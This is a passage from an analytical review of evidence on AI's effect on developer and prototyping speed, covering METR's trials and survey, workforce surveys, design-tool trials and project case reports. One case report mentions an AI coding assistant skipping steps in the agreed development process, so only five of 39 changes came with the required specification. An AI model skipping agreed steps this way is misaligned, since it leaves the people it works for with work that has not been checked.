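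The 19 percent figure seems to be good evidence that these developers were slower on these tasks, but much weaker evidence about anyone else. The exact width of the range deserves less trust, because it depends on whether trials of coding tools vary about as much as trials of medicines or economic policies. The reanalysis suggests that they may vary more.

### The late-2025 trial

METR began repeating the trial with newer tools in August 2025, when more open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) reports that ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, including some that were smaller, younger and closer to greenfield work. The procedure was much the same, but pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour.

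Both groups took less time when they could use AI. METR reports the results as "speedups" of −18 and −4 percent, where the minus sign means a reduction in the time taken.

| Trial and group | Developers | Time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

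The change from 19 percent more time to 18 percent less may not be due only to half a year of progress in AI, because six of the original developers didn't return and the ten who did were working on different tasks. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a change that large, since the two intervals overlap only between 2 and 9 percent more time. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

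METR considers the late-2025 data unreliable mainly because of selection effects. More developers than before refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back some tasks. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The lower pay probably made refusals and withholding more common, so the rise in both is not clear evidence that AI had become more useful.

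Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if METR had randomly assigned it to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the longest tasks when they have to work without AI, the ones they do finish are unusually short, and AI looks worse than it is. This hardly mattered in the early-2025 trial, because developers left about as many tasks unfinished with AI (six) as without it (seven).

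Recording time also became harder for people who did other work while an agent ran. METR judged this problem less severe than the missing developers and tasks, but it affects the people who have gone furthest in running several agents at once, who may also have the most to gain.

### What withheld tasks do to the estimate

A made-up example shows how much withholding tasks can matter. A developer has ten tasks, each of which would take 100 minutes by hand. Six are changes to old code, which take 95 minutes each with AI. The other four are small new tools, which take 25 minutes each with AI. The table shows what the result of a perfectly run trial with no random error would be, depending on which tasks the developer submits.

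| Tasks submitted | Total time without AI | Total time with AI | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1,000 minutes | 670 minutes | 33% |
| Six changes and one new tool | 700 minutes | 595 minutes | 15% |
| Six changes only | 600 minutes | 570 minutes | 5% |

METR's figure of 30 to 50 percent is a share of developers, not of tasks, which makes the effect smaller. If four developers in ten hold back all their new tools and the other six submit everything, the pooled saving in this example is 25 percent, still below the true 33 percent but much closer to it than 5 percent. METR similarly says that selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. If the developers who refuse to take part are the ones AI helps most, their absence would lower the estimate further.

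The early-2025 trial had some of the same problem. One participant later wrote that they had held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. They also left out large, open-ended greenfield work, where AI might have saved more time, because it was hard to define as a neat task. A trial that uses well-defined tasks of two hours or less will tend to exclude prototypes even if every developer is happy to work without AI, because someone starting a prototype often can't say in advance what tasks it will involve.

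The submitted tasks may offer a hint about the missing ones, which cannot be recovered. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the public data using developers' forecasts from before random assignment. Over the whole sample, tasks took about 6 percent less time with AI. The saving was 12 percent on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. The developer with the largest estimated gain took about 25 percent less time.

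So the developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, though they probably still expected too much. An hour is 12 percent of a task that lasts more than eight hours, and tasks in the early-2025 trial averaged only two hours. The split is also weaker evidence than it looks, because TFD tried several thresholds, chose one that produced a large difference, and gives no confidence intervals.

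TFD then roughly adjusted for the missing work by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were absent. It assumed that the missing tasks would save seven percentage points more than the observed ones, which is the difference between 12 and 5 percent. This raises the typical saving from 6 percent to about 10, the midpoint of 6 and 13. It also assumed that the missing developers all resemble the one with the largest gain, and the same adjustment raises their saving from 25 to about 28 percent. Averaging the two groups gives roughly 19 percent from these rounded figures, and TFD reports 20.

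TFD deliberately leaned towards large gains, and its 20 percent figure is not a best guess. The true saving could still be higher, because the calculation assumes that the missing work resembles the most favourable work in the sample. The developer who avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it was describing a saving of 90 percent, far above the estimated saving for any developer in the sample.

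### Unreliable impressions and missing tasks

Some people who cite these trials conclude that developers can't tell whether AI is making them faster, so enthusiastic reports deserve little weight. Others conclude that the developers are right and that the trials found so little benefit because they didn't include the work where AI helps most.

In METR's early-2025 trial, developers believed AI had saved them 20 percent of their time, when it had slowed them down by 19 percent. METR asked about the work they had done in the trial, so the tasks they withheld can't explain this mistake, unless they were answering about their work in general.

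The effect of AI apparently depends on the kind of task, which unreliable impressions alone wouldn't fully explain. The slowdown was worse on familiar work, and the savings in the later trial were larger on tasks where developers had expected larger savings. The evidence that the task matters is thinner than the evidence that impressions are unreliable, because nobody timed the tasks that developers withheld, and their claims about those tasks are themselves impressions.

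AI can save a developer time overall while slowing some of their work. Suppose a developer has 30 hours of maintenance on old code and 20 hours of small new projects, measured by how long they would take without AI. AI makes the maintenance take 19 percent longer, or 35.7 hours, and cuts the new projects by three-quarters, to 5 hours. The total falls from 50 hours to 40.7, a saving of about 19 percent. The developer would be right to say that AI saves about a fifth of their time overall, but a trial that included only the maintenance tasks would correctly show a slowdown.

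This means we can't use METR's figures to decide how much to discount what founders and designers report about prototyping. Developers can also err in the other direction, as Peng and colleagues' freelancers did when they underestimated how much Copilot had helped them. A founder who reports building a prototype ten times as fast may be exaggerating a large gain or roughly right.

### New designs and a later pilot

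METR has proposed several ways around these problems. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, could persuade more people to agree to work without AI. Giving everyone the same fixed task would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but it would be less realistic than having them do their own work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects that even more of the heavy AI users would stay away, and the trial would be worse at detecting an effect.

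METR also plans to rely more on evidence from outside such trials, including records of how developers use AI, tests of what agents can do alone, and questionnaires, such as its 2026 survey of technical workers. Of these designs, a fixed task seems best suited to prototyping. Researchers could give many teams the same product idea, let a random half use AI, and time each team until it had tested a version and decided what to do next, a stage that neither of METR's trials covered.

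METR gave participants a fixed task in a pilot published on 30 November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

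Everyone in the pilot had an AI model, so nobody had to refuse to take part for fear of having to work without AI. But the result only compares a newer model with an older one, and doesn't show how fast people would have been with neither. The 1.8 figure is also based on hours of human work, so elapsed time could have changed by more or less than that. And developers can easily measure a script's running time after every change, but they can rarely measure so easily whether users want a product.

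## The 2026 METR survey: why reported speed and reported value differ

Because respondents don't have to give up AI, a survey can cover work that METR's trials missed. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported being 3 times as fast with AI. Their median estimates for the value of what they produced were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

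All of these gains are self-reported, and they concern a person's work in general rather than one iteration on a prototype. The gap between speed and value still matters for prototyping, because people who can build prototypes with little effort tend to build more of them.

### Who answered and what METR asked

The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years and using coding agents for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code. METR found most of them through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X, and its staff's professional contacts. It paid about 70 percent of them an average of $200 each.

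Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, although the rate was far higher among its own staff and their contacts. METR suspects those who finished the survey had thought about the subject more than most, or had unusual views on it. The medians are therefore a poor guide to technical workers in general, and we can't learn much about startups from only 48 founders and managers.

METR asked respondents how much AI had changed the time that tasks take. It also asked three questions about the value of their work, defined as work that "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to match the value of their last month's work. They also estimated how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. For the third question, they gave a fraction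 of value, which METR intended to be roughly the reciprocal of their answer in months.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other dates. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 (recalled), 2 times for March 2026, and 2.5 times for March 2027 (forecast).

### Faster work on different tasks

A person can truthfully report a threefold gain in speed and a much smaller gain in value, because AI changes which tasks are worth doing. Suppose a programmer works for 10 hours with AI, spending 8 on a feature that would have taken 10 by hand and 2 on a dashboard that would have taken 20. This work would have taken 30 hours by hand, so the programmer was 3 times as fast. But without AI, the programmer would have built only the feature, and AI made building that only 1.25 times as fast.

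METR (2026) set out this distinction in a post published shortly before the survey results. "Old tasks" are those a person would do without AI, and "new tasks" are those the same person chooses once AI is available. For either set,

speed-up = hours needed without AI / hours needed with AI.

Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two speed-ups:

speed-up on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speed-up on new tasks.

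In the example, the programmer could have spent the last two hours on a quarter of another such feature, which would have taken 2.5 hours by hand. Choosing the dashboard instead suggests it was worth at least that much. But it was probably worth less than 20 hours of feature work, or the programmer would have built it even without AI. The gain in value depends on where the dashboard's value falls between those limits.

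| Value of the dashboard, in hours of feature work by hand | Total value, in the same hours | Gain in value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 12.5 | 1.25 times |
| 4 | 14 | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 20 | 2 times |
| 20 | 30 | 3 times |

A dashboard worth between four and ten hours would produce a 1.4 to 2 times gain in value, the same range as the survey's value medians, alongside a threefold gain in speed. The survey answers are therefore compatible, but they may still be inaccurate.

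In an example from METR's post, an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents, which take an hour each with or without AI. The other half goes on pull requests, which take five hours each by hand and one hour with AI. The engineer therefore produces four documents and 0.8 pull requests a day without AI, and four of each with it. METR assumes that both outputs matter and that value equals the square root of their product. AI makes the engineer 1.67 times as fast at the work done in a day without AI and 3 times as fast at the work done in a day with it, while value rises by a factor of 2.24.

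The ordering can fail if people misjudge where AI helps, as the developers in METR's early-2025 trial did. People who do so could move towards tasks that AI does badly, and the speed-up could then be smaller on new tasks than on old ones. People also try things to learn, so their choice of task doesn't always reflect its immediate value.

There is some direct evidence that people take on different work when they have AI. In the sample it used to check its analysis of staff sessions with Claude Code, METR (2026) found that one person would not have done 3.5 of eight pull requests without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47 percent of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they estimated that nobody would otherwise have done 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work, including dashboards and exploratory work that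 would have taken too long by hand.

METR had expected a larger gap between speed and value. If someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours, the speed-up for the whole week is 3.9 times. One minor project could therefore raise the week's speed-up above the survey's median for speed.

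### Prototypes nobody would have built by hand

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that someone does only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. In *Formal Uplift*, a companion to METR's post, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them began making personal apps with Claude Code once Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in a single attempt. An app that would once have taken months took minutes, but they call the gain in value modest. He had written almost no personal software before, which suggests that it hadn't been worth much compared with the effort. In such cases, there is no limit to how many times larger the speed-up on new tasks can be than the gain in value.

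Some extra prototypes are probably Cadillac tasks. A founder who makes ten versions of a sign-up page in a day, when one would have been enough, can truthfully report a huge time saving over making all ten by hand. But the other nine saved no time if they didn't affect any decision.

But if nobody built a prototype by hand, that is fairly weak evidence that it has little value. A prototype that would have taken 20 hours to build by hand might be worth 15 hours of work, so a team would skip it even though it had value. Its value also depends on what the team might learn from it, and an unlikely idea occasionally turns out to be the best one.

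In the earlier example, a team uses AI to build three designs in the two days it used to spend on one. Suppose each design has a 20 percent chance of being what users want. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one design succeeds rises from 20 percent to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, which is 2.4 times as high. If the designs are minor variations on an idea that users will either accept or reject as a whole, the probability stays at 20 percent, though the team could truthfully report a threefold speedup in both cases.

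AI can also shorten the parts of an iteration other than coding. An engineer told Anthropic that a "couple week process" of building, arranging meetings and revising could become a "couple hour working session" with colleagues giving feedback on the spot. This is only one person's estimate, but it covers far more than coding time. Much of the saving presumably comes from not waiting for the next meeting, because someone can change the software while colleagues watch.

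### Checking the answers

METR asked about value in several ways, partly to check whether people contradicted themselves, and their answers were moderately correlated. It gave respondents points for suspicious answers, such as working hours that added up to far more than 100 percent or speed and value moving in opposite directions, and removed ten of the original 359 for having too many points. Most of the main results don't depend on how strict this filter is, but the median speed figure of 3x can change with it, so that figure is somewhat less secure than it looks.

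Answers about months and about the fraction of value differed noticeably, although METR had meant the two questions to be equivalent. METR also expected people to give higher numbers for copies of themselves than for months, because several people sharing one job lose time coordinating, but it found no clear sign of this. Some respondents may not have understood the questions as METR intended, which would be unsurprising because it is strange to imagine hiring copies of yourself.

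Even perfect consistency would show only that people have a stable belief. Respondents recalled a median of 1.3 times for March 2025, which is close to what developers in METR's trial from that period had forecast. The recorded times in that trial showed a slowdown. The survey covered different people and asked about value, so the trial doesn't prove the recalled figure wrong. But the trial's forecasts were so far off that the recalled figure's agreement with them isn't much reassurance.

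METR tried to compare the answers with what people would give up for AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. That seems broadly consistent with a large gain in value, but METR considers it weak evidence because nobody had to pay, some people named more than their whole estimated salary, and employers receive much of the benefit of an employee's extra output.

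METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group it examined. METR suggests that their knowledge of the earlier gap between believed and recorded time may have made their answers more accurate, or too cautious. It also suggests that they may do work that AI helps with less, or be less free to switch to tasks where AI adds the most value. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff were more accurate, but the survey can't separate this from the other explanations.

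METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of at least 10 times on two or more value questions. Two had public results from their work, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted what two others said agents could do. A fifth person did seem to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two. METR could not clearly confirm any of the seven claims, which is a good reason to distrust extreme answers. This is weaker evidence against the medians, since seven answers out of 349 barely affect them.

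### Hours saved in the wider workforce

People outside software report much smaller savings. In March 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026).

| Extra hours needed without AI | Share of people who used AI that week |
|---|---|
| Less than one | 25% |
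| One to two | 31% |
| Three to four | 15% |
| More than four | 15% |
| None | 10% |
| AI made the work take longer | 3% |

For someone who works 40 hours, one or two extra hours would mean a speed-up of only 1.03 to 1.05 times, while a speed-up of 3 times would mean 80 extra hours. The highest answer was "more than four", which covers both five hours and 80. But 81 percent of these workers reported saving four hours or less, or none.

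The two surveys are compatible. Most people in the Census survey used AI for things like searching for information or writing messages, while METR's respondents were programmers and researchers, many of whom used agents heavily. Like METR's speed question, the Census question was about the work people had actually done with AI, so its answers could also overstate the gain in value.

A small group can also save much more time than the average. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults that summer, including 20,275 workers. Nine percent of the workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all hours saved. In information and technology, 74 percent reported saving at least an hour a week, against 33 percent of all workers. Founders who build software with agents could easily be among those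 who save the most. But even eight saved hours added to a 40-hour week give only 1.2 times the working time.

### Why METR still runs surveys

Surveys tend to show larger gains than experiments do, and METR acknowledges that surveys may exaggerate. The size of any exaggeration is hard to estimate because most of the experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the relevant surveys came later, when the tools were much better. METR knows of only one study, its own early-2025 trial, that collected both kinds of evidence from the same people on the same measure.

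METR argues that surveys are useful because every other source of evidence has weaknesses too. Trials have become expensive and lose the people who refuse to work without AI. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI can do, cover a narrow range of tasks and may not reflect ordinary work. Usage records cover many people but only the tasks they chose to give to AI. A survey is cheap, can run inside an AI company, and can include questions that would be very hard to study otherwise, such as how much a person's work is worth to their team.

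Not every survey is useful. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic's earlier *Claude at Work Survey* shows how much wording matters. Its productivity question offered answers such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time", and a respondent could count a dashboard that nobody needed as "more done". Anthropic asked separately how much of the work would not have happened otherwise.

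METR recommends defining value more carefully and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge employees' gains more objectively than the employees do. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, would rather ask employees who understand the different definitions of a gain, even if they are not a representative sample. METR would also like to ask respondents what they would accept in return for losing AI, then take it away from some of them for a month, so that their answers have real consequences.

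For prototyping, a better question would be how long a team would have needed to reach the same product decision without AI. The answer would still be a guess, but it would cover the whole iteration and leave out the hours needed to build by hand the versions that didn't affect the decision.

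## Accounts from teams that built prototypes with AI

Few teams record how long they take to reach a product decision, but many have described building prototypes with AI. For *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2025) held hour-long interviews in May and June 2025 with 22 people who work on digital products. Nine were designers, and the others were engineers, founders, user researchers and product managers. All had used vibe-coding tools, such as Cursor or Lovable, for professional work or substantial side projects.

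Li and colleagues interviewed 22 people but did not time any of their work. They recruited on social networks and in online communities for AI-assisted development, then chose the 22 from 50 respondents to cover a range of roles and companies. The sample probably leaves out people who tried these tools briefly and gave up. The interviews are good evidence of how people use the tools and where they get stuck, but weak evidence of how much time the tools save.

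### From an idea to a working prototype

Li and colleagues divide the work into four stages: ideation, generation, debugging and review. During ideation, people break a vague idea into parts, collect screenshots and earlier designs, and talk through options with a chatbot. During generation, they describe the product to a coding tool and adjust the result in small steps, because a broad request can undo things that already worked. During debugging, they repair the code, partly by hand. During review, they use the prototype themselves and check that it looks and behaves as it should. If they find a problem, they return to an earlier stage.

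Ideation, generation and debugging are all part of build time. Review is a kind of testing, but the builder does it. None of the four stages involves testing with outside users or deciding what to do next. So when participants said AI had made iteration faster, they may often have meant the loop of prompting and fixing, which can run many times within one iteration.

Designers have traditionally drawn polished mock-ups in a program such as Figma, collected comments on them, and then handed them to engineers. Several participants also said they now skipped the mock-ups and went straight to a working prototype, leaving the visual details for later. A user researcher explained that at this point you only want to know whether the idea works. For large projects that needed exact visuals and agreement among many people, participants still preferred Figma.

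Skipping the mock-up could shorten an iteration more than faster coding does, because the team no longer waits for comments on it. One engineer, describing handoffs between roles, said that what "used to take weeks can now be done in just a few days". That is too vague to give a single figure, since it could mean going from three working weeks to three days, which is five times as fast, or from two working weeks to four days, which is 2.5 times as fast.

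Adobe Design's *Unexpected lessons from an AI-assisted prototyping experiment*, written by a designer at Adobe, describes a similar experience. The designer's team worked directly in the code of Firefly, Adobe's AI image tool, and built two features into a production version in eight business days. The designer spent 20 minutes to an hour sketching a few key screens, where a single feature might once have needed dozens. But the team included a product manager and three engineers, who reviewed the changes and built the infrastructure that made fast iteration safe. The designer writes that "None of this worked because of the tools." The account doesn't compare the result with the same five people working this closely without AI, who might also have been much faster than usual.

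### Where the work slowed down

Li and colleagues' participants were much less happy with small changes than with first versions. Moving a button could break other parts of the page, and the tool sometimes stopped following earlier instructions or repeated failed attempts to fix a fault. Connecting the prototype to databases and outside services caused more trouble. One participant's two AI tools kept undoing each other's work, and another's prototype ran locally but kept failing in the cloud.

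Participants also reported that AI could slow iteration once they had a minimum viable product (the first version complete enough for real customers), especially if they were experienced and wanted precise control. A product manager said it was easy to spend a whole day on small changes and still not be happy with the result. Measuring productivity by the number of versions would make that day look very productive, even if it led to no decision.

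Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, describe the same pattern from building their own code-analysis tool. When the first screens appeared, they felt they had done "weeks of work in minutes". But the analysis results didn't display correctly, and each time they asked the AI for a fix, it added hundreds of lines of code without fixing the fault. They eventually read the code themselves and found a simple mismatch in how the interface and the server exchanged data. If the team needed those results on screen to test the idea, the build time includes the debugging as well as the first "minutes".

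Some of these problems matter little for a prototype. A team that wants to show an idea to five people may never need a cloud server. But edits that break other parts of the prototype affect every round after the first, and without recorded times we can't tell whether slower later rounds cancel out the time saved in the first.

Suppose each round of building takes two days by hand. With AI, the first round takes half a day, and each later round takes half a day longer than the one before. By the fourth round, AI no longer saves any time on that round, but the total with AI stays lower until the seventh round, when both reach 14 days. A team that stops after three rounds would be right to praise the tool, and so would a team that complains after ten. (This assumes that work by hand doesn't slow down as the prototype grows, which is generous to working by hand.)

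### Timed changes to a prototype

A little measured evidence on design tools comes from *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial with 50 designers and 50 product managers. All four researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool they tested. Half of each group could use Figma Make, which edits a design in response to written requests, and the other half edited by hand. Everyone tried to make three changes to a social media design: a dark colour scheme, a new menu item, and a comment panel that opens with a click. A moderator timed the work until the result matched a picture of the target.

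People using Figma Make spent 27 percent less total time on the three tasks, a saving of 15 minutes, or about 20 percent less when each task is weighted equally. Product managers cut their total time by 35 percent and designers by 17 percent. The designers' result is barely statistically significant, and in another of the trial's models their saving is only about three minutes and could easily be due to chance. Their only clear gain was on the comment panel, the hardest task.

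These times include only people who finished. Figma Make enabled some product managers to make a change they otherwise could not, raising the share who completed the comment panel by 38 percentage points. These extra finishers were probably slower than average, so the times may understate how much the tool helped product managers.

The trial measured how long participants took to make small edits when they had a picture of the finished result. They didn't have to decide what to change or wait for a colleague's opinion. If the 20 percent saving applied to the two days of coding in the five-day iteration, the whole iteration would be 8 percent shorter.

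In *AI Prototyper*, Salangsingha, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested their own Figma plugin on 11 students, who had 45 minutes to make up to four phone screens each. The five students with the plugin finished all 20 of their screens, while the six without it finished 13 of 24. The true difference in speed could be larger, since everyone with the plugin reached the four-screen limit. But the trial was tiny, and the researchers did not separately measure the time students spent correcting the generated screens.

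### The onboarding assistant and its halved ratio

Reports on whole projects cover far more work than these trials, but they have to rely on estimates of how long the project would have taken without AI. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (Neves, Gama and Garcia, 2026) follows six students who built an assistant for programmers new to a codebase. The assistant answered questions about the code, gave guided tours and mapped how the parts depended on each other. Over one academic term, the team used AI for nearly all the coding and produced about 21,000 lines of code, not counting tests.

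Neves and colleagues recorded the project's costs in three layers.

| Layer | Where the figure comes from | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spending | Billing records | Three months of GitHub Copilot, plus two small services | $69 |
| Human work | Hours the students logged | 35.2 hours | $235 |
| The same work without AI | An estimate made afterwards | 329 hours | $3,005 |

The project cost $304 with AI, and the estimated cost without AI was 9.9 times as high. Neves and colleagues first calculated a ratio of 19.4. They call the project a cautionary tale because two mistakes had roughly doubled the ratio without making it look wrong.

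One mistake was to estimate AI spending by multiplying the amount of text the coding agent processed by a published price, although the team paid a flat monthly fee. This led to the false conclusion that the choice of AI model largely determined the cost. The other mistake was to price the work without AI at wages from Brazil's largest cities, which were about 85 percent above those in the region where the students worked. Correcting the wages lowered the estimated cost without AI from $5,678 to $3,005.

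Correcting the wages accounts for nearly all of the fall to 9.9, since dividing the old $5,678 by the corrected $304 gives 18.7.

Neither mistake affected the hours, which are more relevant to prototyping. The estimate of 329 hours is 9.3 times the 35.2 hours logged, but both figures are uncertain. The students logged less than six hours each over a whole term, and if they left as many hours unlogged as they logged, the true ratio is about 4.7. The 329 hours are the students' guess at how long the work would have taken a senior developer who already knew the technology. Neves and colleagues think that assumption makes the guess conservative, and they treat the ratio as only a rough order of magnitude.

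Even an accurate ratio of labour hours would not show that the assistant was ready sooner. One professional working 40 hours a week could do 329 hours of work in a little over eight weeks. The students worked on the project only a few hours at a time and paid for three months of Copilot, so they may well have taken longer than eight weeks.

### The exam-grading application after its third day

In October 2026, Weber and colleagues described an exam-grading program whose first version took one developer three working days. The developer wrote no code by hand. That version had 415 automated tests, and the developer used the program to grade 324 answers from 27 students in a real exam.

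Much of the later effort went into checking whether the program worked correctly. One feature, a report for students, met its specification and passed its tests, but it gave students a list of checkboxes when they needed readable feedback, and it took two revisions to fix. Four other features passed every automated test and then failed in real use, partly because the tests used a stand-in for the AI model that did the grading. In one case, the real model's answer was cut off and the feature silently produced nothing. A more serious fault made changes to one exam appear in another. Several hundred tests missed it, but the developer found it by using the program.

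Putting the program on a server exposed four more problems, including a missing component and a password setting that the server software garbled. Once the developer had written down the solutions, a first installation took about 30 minutes.

The code also needed reorganising. The developer had suggested moving the scoring rules into one place, but accepted the AI assistant's advice that this would be over-engineering. That same afternoon, the developer added a second way of grading, and about 15 screens, each with its own copy of the rules, showed wrong or empty results. The developer had to bring the rules together that night. During these repairs, the assistant also skipped steps in the agreed process, and only five of that day's 39 code changes came with the required written specification.

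Much of this work turned a prototype into software that other people could rely on. A team that only wanted to know whether AI could propose useful grades might have stopped after the first exam. Three days therefore seems a fair figure for building the first version, and adding all the later work would be misleading. The revisions to the student report are different, because they were further iterations on an idea that the developer had to see working before judging.

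Hidden faults can also make user tests of a prototype misleading. Yoshimi, Terasaki and Yamada built an online catalogue that began as a three-day hackathon project (*Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent*, 2026). The catalogue scored each piece of software partly on whether it had an introductory document. When the catalogue failed to download that document, it recorded the document as missing and lowered the score, with no error message. Users testing the catalogue would have seen wrong scores that looked right. Over eight days, the team made 54 commits and filed 25 issues, and spent a substantial part of the work repeatedly searching for failures.

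Neither report has a comparison without AI, and Weber and colleagues call their numbers descriptive. The same developer later built a second program, for reviewing documents, in about two working days. This suggests the first result was not a fluke, but the person, the AI assistant and the method were nearly the same.

### Why rebuilding everything by hand sets an upper bound

Epoch AI studied 41 main contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. For each merged pull request, three AI models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to produce the same change by hand. Epoch AI took the median estimate and spread those hours over the days the contributor had worked on the pull request.

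In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced at least 24 hours' worth of such work on 8 percent of their working days, up from 2 percent a year earlier. No one could have done that much by hand in a day. The 2 percent is only two days out of 101, but the later figure is high enough that the rise probably isn't all chance.

Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved. Without AI, an engineer could have rebuilt the same code by hand, but a simpler solution might have been equally useful and taken less time.

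Suppose an engineer spends four hours with AI on a settings page that would take 30 hours to reproduce by hand. A plainer page that users like just as much would take 10 hours by hand. The judges' method gives a saving of 26 hours, but AI saved only six. The gap is larger for tasks that the engineer would have skipped without AI.

The bound depends on the accuracy of the estimates behind it. For the typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. When METR checked its similar method against 34 estimates by people, the AI judge's estimates were usually higher, and typically within a factor of two or three. Epoch AI's judges were given less of the work than METR's, so that check doesn't directly show how accurate Epoch AI's estimates are.

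Epoch AI counted only code that became part of the product, so an engineer who built three prototypes and kept none of them would add nothing to the total. METR likewise told its judge to count rejected or abandoned work as zero. This rule is sensible for finished software, but a team may learn what it needed to know from a prototype it abandons, and building that prototype by hand would have taken time too.

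### What a log would need to record

Most of these accounts would be far more useful if the teams had logged their hours. *Jas* (2026) describes a drawing program that one developer built with AI in the evenings over 48 days. The developer estimated the hours afterwards, mainly from commit times, at between 120 and 160. The top of that range is a third higher than the bottom, and the range covers only the time actually worked, not how long the project would have taken without AI.

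A prototyping log should record when each iteration starts and ends, and when the first testable version is ready. METR (2026) recommends measuring how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand, and suggests using tool logs or screen recordings. In its study of staff sessions, METR counted each ten-minute period in which a person typed a message, and counted it only once if several agents were running. This method works for measuring labour, but measuring elapsed time also requires the date and time of each step.

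The team should write down the question a prototype is meant to answer before building it, then record what the test showed and what they decided. Otherwise, the record won't distinguish a day of aimless changes from a day when the team settled whether to continue. The team should also log each abandoned version separately, with the hours spent on it and the reason for stopping.

In this invented log, a team building an app that books tennis courts lists its questions first, then draws lots to decide which ones to explore with AI.

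| Question | AI allowed | Days building | Days testing and deciding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do players want text reminders? | Yes | 1 | 4 | Dropped the idea |
| Will clubs share their calendars? | No | 3 | 4 | Kept the idea |
| Can players split a payment? | Yes | 2 | 0 | Abandoned before testing |
| Can players split a payment? (second version) | Yes | 1 | 4 | Kept the idea |
| Do players want a waiting list? | No | 3 | 3 | Dropped the idea |

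Every version that reached a test took one day to build with AI and three days without it, so building these versions was three times as fast with AI. The average time to answer a question was only 8 percent shorter, at 6 days with AI, including the abandoned version, compared with 6.5 days without it.

The comparison without AI is the hardest part to arrange. Drawing lots to decide when to use AI helps only if the team chooses its questions beforehand and lists any it refuses to explore without AI. The team should also agree on how good a version has to be before testing starts, because some developers in METR's later trial said that AI changed the quality of their finished work. If a team won't work without AI at all, it can estimate how long each version would take without it before building that version. This avoids hindsight but doesn't replace a measurement.

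A team would also need many more entries than this. Suppose iteration times vary so much that one often takes twice or half as long as a typical one, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 on a logarithmic scale. With n iterations of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

0.7 × √(2/n).

With ten iterations using AI and ten without, the 95 percent interval would extend a factor of about 1.85 above and below the estimate, so the team could barely detect a halving of its iteration time. To distinguish a 20 percent reduction from chance, it would need roughly 76 iterations of each kind. Few teams build that many prototypes, so several would probably have to keep the same kind of log and pool their results.

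## Startups: time from first website to product launch

Few startups keep a detailed log, but many have public records of when their website first appeared and when they first launched a product. Cao and Bhatia (2025), in *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used these dates to estimate whether AI had shortened the time between the two events. They took the launch dates from Product Hunt, a site where founders present new digital products to early users. Among 50,510 ventures with both dates, the median time was five months. The average was more than 13 months because some ventures took years.

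*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) describes a Product Hunt launch as the point where an idea becomes a publicly visible venture. Many founders launch there to test whether anyone wants the product. The time from first website to launch leaves out the end of that test, when founders see how people respond and decide what to do next. It can also include several earlier prototypes, private trials with friends, and months when the founder was busy with another job. It is still a closer measure of iteration time than the minutes spent on a coding task.

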